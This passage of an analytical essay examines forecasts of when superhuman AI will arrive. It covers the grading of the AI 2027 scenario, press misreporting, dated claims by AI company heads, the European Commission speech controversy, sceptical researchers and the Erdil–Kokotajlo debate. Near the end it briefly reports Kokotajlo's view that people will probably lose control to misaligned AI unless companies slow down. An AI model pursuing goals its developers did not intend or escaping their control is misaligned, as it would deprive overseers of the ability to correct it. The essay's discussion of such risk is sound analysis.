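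Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes what follows from it. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report provides no evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to TED-AI. That step may need data from fields such as medicine or engineering, which an AI can't generate just by being good at AI research. Someone who already expected this obstacle has no reason to change their mind because of the report. The objection applies much more to the TED-AI forecast than to the one for a superhuman researcher.

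Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group has moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

### Comparing the scenario with events

The authors can also check their dates by comparing *AI 2027* with actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%.

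The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches the Automated Coder about 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching that milestone takes 1.75 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, until mid-2027. At 60% of the pace, it takes about 2.9 years, until early 2028.

The calculation assumes that a single pace can summarise many different predictions. In February, changing only the averaging method raised the result from between 58% and 66% to as much as 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the actual speed-up from AI was only 17% of the predicted amount. A reply there pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since risen from 80% of the prediction to above it.

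The November update reversed the earlier assessment of AI's contribution to research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that a 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up may have grown very quickly during 2026, or the estimates may be too uncertain to support either the earlier assessment or the new one.

The scenario's political predictions have done worse. By August the group had seen no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects. Leading American companies were not yet secure against AI agents, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain was well protected against criminals and disgruntled employees by then. The largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. In a discussion of the August post, one of the forecasters suggested leaving this prediction out of the estimated pace, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.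 That is reasonable for estimating AI timelines, but it would also remove the group's worst result from the average.

### How newspapers reported a retreat

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc wrote that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing the date. The AI Futures Project published a correction that month identifying three mistakes.

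Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also compared the old mode, or most likely year, with the new model's output at median settings. That output comes from a single run with every input at its median, so it is not a median forecast either. A median forecast is the middle result of many runs with different inputs, and the two can be far apart. All four newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo, although the group's website was using Lifland's inputs by default.

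The newspapers were right that both forecasters had moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had gone from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. But starting the comparison at 2027 instead of at their earlier medians added about a year to Kokotajlo's change and about four to Lifland's. Using Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo exaggerated Kokotajlo's change further, since Lifland expected TED-AI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

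The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode, so a reporter would have had trouble finding two comparable dates. It has since changed the website to use Kokotajlo's inputs by default. Reports that the forecasts had moved later were also soon out of date. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier in April, and about half a year earlier again in August.

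Similar simplifications still occur in otherwise careful coverage. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a discussion with the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil by writing that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". In the same introduction, Patel reports that Kokotajlo actually puts the probability of AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is two years away, at more than 50%.

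### Putting a year in the title

Alexander's reasons for keeping 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 were that Kokotajlo still thought 2027 the most likely year and that changing the story "would be annoying". Lifland offers a better defence on AXRP, arguing that a detailed account of the future is less likely to be true than a vague one but gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. The dates have proved useful in this way, since they made it possible to calculate that events were running at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace.

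However, that argument supports putting dates in the story, not in the title. Many people saw the title without reading the forecasts behind it, and a year alone doesn't show that the authors thought a later date more likely than not. The opening calls the scenario "our best guess", which readers could easily take to mean that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. The authors discussed their uncertainty in the original text, but they didn't add the note explaining that 2027 was a mode, with later medians, until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The scenario would have been just as testable without a year in its title, but it would probably have attracted less attention, and the authors wanted a broad public debate.

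The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", describes what its authors think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that action, it would have arrived in 2030. The authors call the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. The title is not evidence that the group now expects superintelligence in 2040, since the delay is worth proposing only if superintelligence could otherwise arrive much sooner.

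## Dates given by the heads of AI companies

The AI Futures Project publishes ranges of dates with probabilities. The heads of AI companies usually give a single year or a short span without a probability, often in an interview or essay. Governments have taken these dates seriously enough that one appeared in a speech by the president of the European Commission.

| Speaker | Statement made | Milestone | Date given | Probability |
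|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything | Two or three years away | None |
| Anthropic, as a company | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By late 2025 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | Practically certain |
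| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Late 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028 | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Powerful AI | Perhaps in one to two years, perhaps much later | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years | None |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |

Only Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a probability that leaves substantial room for error. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 50% and offered 65% as a provisional estimate. Legg has used "Minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do, a much lower bar than outperforming the best experts.

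Hassabis means something more demanding by AGI. He has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His estimate of two to three years puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029. In August 2025 he had said five to ten years. Kanchwala reports an estimate of three to five years from earlier in 2026, though other outlets quote longer estimates from the same period.

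Altman's prediction was about useful agents, not superhuman AI. OpenAI's date for automated research is closer to a forecast of superhuman AI, but Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented it as an internal goal and said the company "may be quite wrong" about it. Musk also predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists that prediction as missed.

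### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic's forecast is the most useful to examine in detail because the company made it officially and described the milestone at length. By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It could do anything a remote worker can, with more skill than the most capable humans, and could work unsupervised on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

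The date is less clear than the milestone. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared Anthropic's statements and found that they differ in strength:

- Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, says powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.
- Anthropic's March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House says "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and cites the essay for this.
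- The advice itself says they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- The same document says powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

The blog post stated as an expectation what the essay it cited had described only as a possibility. Greenblatt reads "we expect" as a probability above 50%, and "could" as perhaps 25% or more. The promise about the current administration suggests roughly 80% by January 2029, which would be compatible with either reading for early 2027. He settles on about 50% for his analysis.

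The company's later wording is weaker. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out, and sees "a strong chance it could be very soon". He presents this as repeating the 2024 essay. But one to two years from January 2026 means 2027 or early 2028, so the earliest date is about a year later than in that essay, though the wait sounds the same.

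### What would count as failure

A prediction about AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners is hard to score, since people could argue for years about what "smarter" means. Greenblatt replaces it with three things powerful AI should be able to automate:

1. Nearly all AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as human researchers would make.
2. Nearly all the remote work in scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields.
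3. The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to replace perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States at once.

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. This is generous, since he would normally take "early 2027" to end in April. The first test matters most because AI companies' own staff could judge it fairly quickly. The other two could take longer, since an AI may need time to learn the details of a particular job. Anthropic didn't promise to release such a system by then, so it could in principle meet the deadline in secret.

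How much a miss should count against Anthropic depends on the probability it had in mind. Suppose a reader finds Anthropic's view and Greenblatt's 6% equally credible today. If "we expect" meant 50%, the reader's confidence in Anthropic's view after a miss should be:

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.94) ≈ 35%

If the company meant only 25%, the same miss would leave that confidence at 44%, only slightly below where it started. If it meant 80%, confidence would fall to 18%. A hit would raise it to at least 81% in all three cases, because a hit is so unlikely on Greenblatt's view. A company that leaves out the probability can therefore get most of the credit if it is right, and later choose the least embarrassing reading if it is wrong. Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but asks it to admit the error if the prediction fails.

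### Progress towards the deadline

Greenblatt did not want to wait until July 2027 to find out, so he worked backwards to what AI should be able to do at earlier dates if Anthropic was right. Anthropic had published few such intermediate predictions. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
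|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes a day's engineering task |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes a two-week task |
| September 2026 | 5x | Usually completes a task of many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | Fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Fully automates AI research |
| March 2027 | Not applicable | Powerful AI has finished training |

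Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly as the March 2026 row describes. METR's trend at the time implied a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. He assumed that horizons on a company's own engineering work are about half as long as on METR's tasks.

Public models have since reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Halving that gives 13.5 hours, a little under two working days. This is better than Greenblatt expected, but well short of the two weeks in the June row and far from full automation. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the companies' unreleased models may be ahead.

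The overall pace of research supports Anthropic more. Greenblatt had thought that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The AI Futures Project interprets METR's assessment to mean that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress by about that much. Either engineers are getting far more help than he expected by now, or research speeds up with less help than he thought. Either way, his original 6% looks somewhat low. He had said he would raise it to about 15% if the June row came true.

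He had other reasons for doubt that the events of 2026 haven't removed. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones. The last few skills needed for full automation may be the hardest to teach. He also thought powerful AI might come one to four years after automated engineering, so even if AI had fully automated engineering by December 2026, powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027.

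The counterargument he found most persuasive relies more on recent experience than on trends. About 18 months before he wrote, AI could barely work as a software agent, but by late 2025 it did so fairly well. Someone who had watched that happen from inside a company might reasonably expect the remaining progress to take another 18 months, and might distrust a trend line fitted mostly to models that could hardly do the work.

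### What company heads know and what they gain

80,000 Hours argues against dismissing company heads mainly because they know the technology and see new systems before anyone else does. Their recent record is another reason to take them seriously, since Todd found them only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months.

Access to unreleased models can't fully explain the early dates, though. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon, although many colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Those colleagues presumably had access to many of the same models. Also, a finished but unreleased model is good evidence of what the public will be using in a few months but much weaker evidence about 2029.

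Heads of AI companies are likely to give early dates even if they are sincere. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to found an AI company, and investors are more likely to fund them.

The heads of AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus for its public share offering, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate, so the company is relying on very fast growth. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who thought powerful AI was twenty years away would have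 little reason to fund this plan.

An early date may help with recruitment too, since ambitious researchers want to be where the decisive work happens. It can also influence policy. Anthropic included its date in advice to the White House, where a short deadline makes every recommendation more urgent. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and others have accused technology executives of using fear of an AI race to set countries against each other.

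However, a company that announces a dangerous technology for next year invites regulation, and looks foolish if nothing happens. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 he told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "We need to slow down", which suggests that selling AI is not his only aim. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts possible nationalisation among the political risks. A government that expected millions of artificial geniuses within a year would have an obvious motive to take control of them. Such warnings also expose the company to ridicule, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some people regard them as "Silicon Valley sci-fi".

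The prospectus is weaker evidence than it first appears that Anthropic is being honest against its own interests. Companies selling shares routinely list what could go wrong, partly because investors may sue over undisclosed risks. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The slowdown Anthropic supports would apply to the whole industry, so it would not give competitors an advantage.

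Warnings of extinction may well put off investors and customers, so the people who make them are probably sincere. But the claim that AI will soon do most valuable work attracts investment, and a company can make it without mentioning extinction. The argument from regulation and ridicule is therefore a better defence of Amodei's warnings than of his dates.

### How a company date reached the European Commission

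In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible long-term EU budget and used AI as an example of how quickly things change. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, which officials designed in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

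The ICCL filed a freedom of information request asking for the basis of von der Leyen's claim. The Commission eventually supplied statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to the companies building AI. On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 initial signatories. A week later there were more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who had both campaigned against the statement.

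RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". That claim would have been fine in the speech, but von der Leyen did not make it there. Her phrase "approach human reasoning" is, however, weaker than "human-level AI".

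Her wording was also firmer than Amodei's in his essay, where he wrote that 2026 was possible but so was a much later date. Anyone who heard only the speech would have taken the date for the Commission's own assessment, because she said "we expect" and named no source.

The speech's comparison with 2050 made the change look larger than it was, because it set an older date typical of researchers' forecasts against a new one from company heads. The gap between those dates was 24 years. The 2050 date roughly matched surveys of AI researchers at the time, or was even a little early, since AI Impacts' respondents in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by 2061. By the 2023 survey in the same series, that date had moved to 2047, a shift of 14 years among researchers.

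The letter also has weaknesses. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), call the executives' claims "marketing statements" that lack "empirical evidence and formal proof". A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, and nobody can formally prove a forecast. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises the signatories as saying that no empirical data support predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR's time-horizon trend, published eight months earlier, is at least some evidence for such predictions, despite its limits.

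Later events have not settled the argument, because von der Leyen never defined "approach human reasoning". She named 2026, and her defenders could point to AI's breakthroughs in mathematics that year, and her critics to the ordinary office work that the same generation of models still gets wrong. Even if the prediction turned out roughly right, the Commission had no independent assessment to support it when she made it.

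It is harder to show that the date changed any policy. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. These are evidence that the Commission takes the companies' expectations seriously, but not that it would have planned differently without them. The speech's case for a flexible budget didn't depend on a date, because von der Leyen argued soon after the AI claim that nobody can know where innovation will lead by the end of the next budget.

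### A joint statement without a date

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about automating AI research. It gives no year for this, but says the companies "believe they could be close" to it, that the resulting speed-up is "hard to predict", and that AI may advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the most advanced AI development if that becomes necessary.

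Amodei, Clark and Pachocki all signed the statement, although each had put his name to an earlier date for powerful AI or automated research. The statement gives no date, but they had not necessarily changed their minds. More than a thousand people could hardly have agreed on one year, and naming 2027 would have lost the support of anyone who expected 2032. People who expect early dates also don't need them to make their case. Building the means to slow down takes time, so the request makes sense for anyone who thinks automated research might arrive within several years.

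The signatories' personal comments vary, though all of them signed the same statement. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, gives no year but writes that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who has worked in AI for a decade, also gives no year. She says the speed of progress surprises her every few months, however often she revises her predictions.

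## Researchers who expect slower progress

Many researchers think the dates that heads of AI companies give for superhuman AI are far too early. Some doubt that today's methods can produce AGI at all, and others doubt that AI can keep speeding up its own development. Other researchers expect very capable AI but think it will change society slowly, which doesn't by itself imply a later date for superhuman AI.

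### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, assembled 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 people for its March report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, a figure that has been widely reported. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were from North America.

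The question was about a method and did not mention a date, so the 76% is not a forecast for 2040. Suppose one respondent gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and, if it fails, gives other methods a 40% chance of succeeding in time. Their overall chance of AGI by 2040 is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%. A second respondent has the same doubts about scaling but gives other methods only a 5% chance. Both are counted in the 76%, although the second respondent's overall chance is only 24%.

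Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents. The article also went further than the respondents had, since someone who thinks scaling won't be enough may still consider it a necessary part of the solution.

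AI methods have also changed since the survey. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, points out in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that since GPT-1 in 2018, developers have not only made models larger but also changed the architecture, found new ways to gather and process data, and added reasoning and agents. It is hard to tell whether the respondents were right, because it is unclear whether "current approaches" includes these additions. If it does, they were doubting the combination that produced the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. Otherwise, the field has already moved beyond the method they were asked about.

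The panel's more specific criticisms are easier to check. The Decoder lists weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. METR's time horizons suggest planning has improved greatly, at least in software, but learning on the job is still a problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, although he expects superintelligence by 2030.

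### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had published papers on AI. The team ran the survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked about risks, benefits and public attitudes, but chose not to ask for predictions. They argue that surveys like AI Impacts' treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are.

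About 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. From a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk.

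O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Answers to their question don't support so strong a conclusion. A researcher might give human extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Another might expect superhuman AI by 2030 and worry mainly about who controls it. A further 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately from existential risk.

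The low response rate is another weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey:

| People counted | Number | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Even the highest of these figures is about half the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also offered no payment, so self-selection may be a bigger problem than in Grace's surveys, and a large sample doesn't correct for it. The O'Donovan survey is useful evidence about researchers' priorities in mid-2024, but it isn't a reason to forecast a later date for superhuman AI.

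### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most influential case for gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They think a "normal" technology can still have major effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics," and called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution.

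Those who expect slower progress distinguish what AI can do from the effect it has. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and finally people and organisations change how they work. The last step is often the slowest, and better models don't necessarily speed it up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example. AI may well accelerate drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

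The need for real-world experience can also limit how fast AI learns. A chess program can play itself millions of times, because losing does no harm and the rules determine who won. A self-driving car needs experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so its developers have to expand its use gradually. If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, extra computing power alone won't provide the necessary experience.

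Slow adoption is a good reason to expect superhuman AI to take time to affect the economy, but a much weaker reason to expect HLMI or TED-AI to arrive late, since neither milestone depends on adoption. AI companies can also use their own models immediately, and improving software doesn't require testing on patients or roads. If AI took over AI research, it might find ways for models to learn from far less experience.

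In his keynote, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He names recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, as a possible cause, but doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Their response to the results of 2026

In September 2026 Narayanan commented on an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's work AI now does. He argued that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI. A company can automate every task without automating the whole process, and it can automate the process without making faster progress. Anthropic's highest level of automation was still at 0%.

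Narayanan offers software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. If he is right, people will continue to limit the pace of research even at a company that automates most of it.

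METR's November assessment is evidence against part of this argument, because Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had accelerated even though people still did some of the work. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up fits Narayanan's view better.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verifiable answers and open-ended ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later that month was an extreme case of a verifiable task, because a computer could check every step. It showed that AI can produce the most difficult kind of original work, but not that it can do so when nobody can quickly judge the result.

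Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology doesn't depend on AI performing badly. When some people moved towards this view because GPT-5 disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these people might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't refute it. Sustained self-improvement inside a company would be a more serious challenge, and their team has begun testing for the abilities that would require.

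### A test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had spent months on and submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

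The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the human researchers', but rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small, handmade or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

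Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. They identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. More time or money would probably not have helped much, since both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the credit unspent.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these limits because ordinary blind review is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

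A more important limitation is the age of the models. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, but companies have released considerably stronger models since. Narayanan left these failures out of his September argument because AI might soon overcome them. The test supports the claim that AI's research judgement lagged behind its engineering in mid-2026, but it can't show how long the gap will last.

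### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast in late November 2026. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

| | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | More than 50% |
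| Fully automated AI research | No date given in Patel's summary | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Full automation | Median of 2040 | No date given in Patel's summary |
| Pausing AI development | Too early | Wants AI companies to slow down substantially |

The 20% figure is Patel's summary. Erdil himself said "maybe that's 10-20% likely" over the next three years, which run to November 2029. His estimate for an explosion before 2029 could therefore be somewhat lower than 20%.

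They differ mainly over what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI companies have fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, but better AI uses these resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI. To cause an explosion in progress, perhaps ten years' worth in six months, this loop has to repeat many times before it runs out of improvements. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to show that this is likely.

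An invented example shows why the question matters so much. Suppose AI has taken over AI research, and the first doubling of its software's efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient:

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 13% shorter | About 35 months |
| The same | 60 months |
| 15% longer | About 122 months |

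A modest difference in how quickly improvements become harder to find lengthens the wait from three years to ten. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show which row is most realistic, because it compares two periods in which the company was also adding computing power and people were still doing part of the research.

Kokotajlo's answer to the argument that AI learns too slowly from the real world is that progress will probably accelerate a great deal once AI research is fully automated. He expects this to remove present weaknesses fairly quickly, such as AI needing far more data than people need. His answer is plausible for weaknesses that better software can fix, but less so where progress depends on slow experiments or scarce data.

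Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has moved towards Kokotajlo's position. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers, and what he thinks that progress implies for AI research. His inference is weaker if AI research depends on the kind of judgement the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

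Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who describes himself as a moderate, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI is making AI research much easier. He expected at least a year of rapid progress, but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. In September, he argued in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the competitive culture around the leading companies in San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. This may help explain why insiders' forecasts move together, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

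### How far apart the two forecasts are

The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts is smaller than it may appear. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, so new evidence would raise Erdil's forecast to 50% if it were four times as likely to appear when an explosion is coming as when it isn't. If he starts from 10%, the evidence would need to be nine times as likely. A few surprising results about automated research could provide evidence that strong.

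Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation also makes him an unusual example of a sceptic. If an explosion by 2029 has a 20% chance and would lead to full automation by 2040, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points he gives to that date. The other 30 must come from the 80% of cases without an early explosion, so he implicitly gives full automation about a 38% chance by 2040 even if no explosion happens by 2029. With a 10% chance of an explosion, that figure would be 44%.

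Patel's summary doesn't define full automation. If Erdil means roughly what AI Impacts means by full automation of labour, his 50% chance by 2040 is about four times the chance implied by the 2023 survey. He would then expect much faster progress than most AI researchers did in 2023, even though he expects much slower progress than Kokotajlo does.

Erdil used to expect much slower progress. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, he estimated that AI would take 40 years to be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs, while Kokotajlo estimated four. A commenter later judged that AI was progressing substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive. By the time of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Patel, Erdil's forecast was 2045 or later and he didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. The milestones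 differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but his views have clearly moved towards Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about what to do now. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, unless AI companies slow down substantially. When Patel introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, partly because his forecast applies only if there is no such slowdown. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's subtitle suggests one reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

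They also differ over how well very powerful AI would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. But according to Patel, both think that even a 20% chance of an explosion requires a serious plan. Both also want the United States to stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These predictions will be easier to check than a claim about superintelligence, but they won't help much in judging which of the two forecasts is more accurate, because Kokotajlo presumably expects AI to do these things too.

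### Economists disagree more about the effects

In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about its effects. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Each person estimated the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy under each scenario. The scenarios were much like those the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel.

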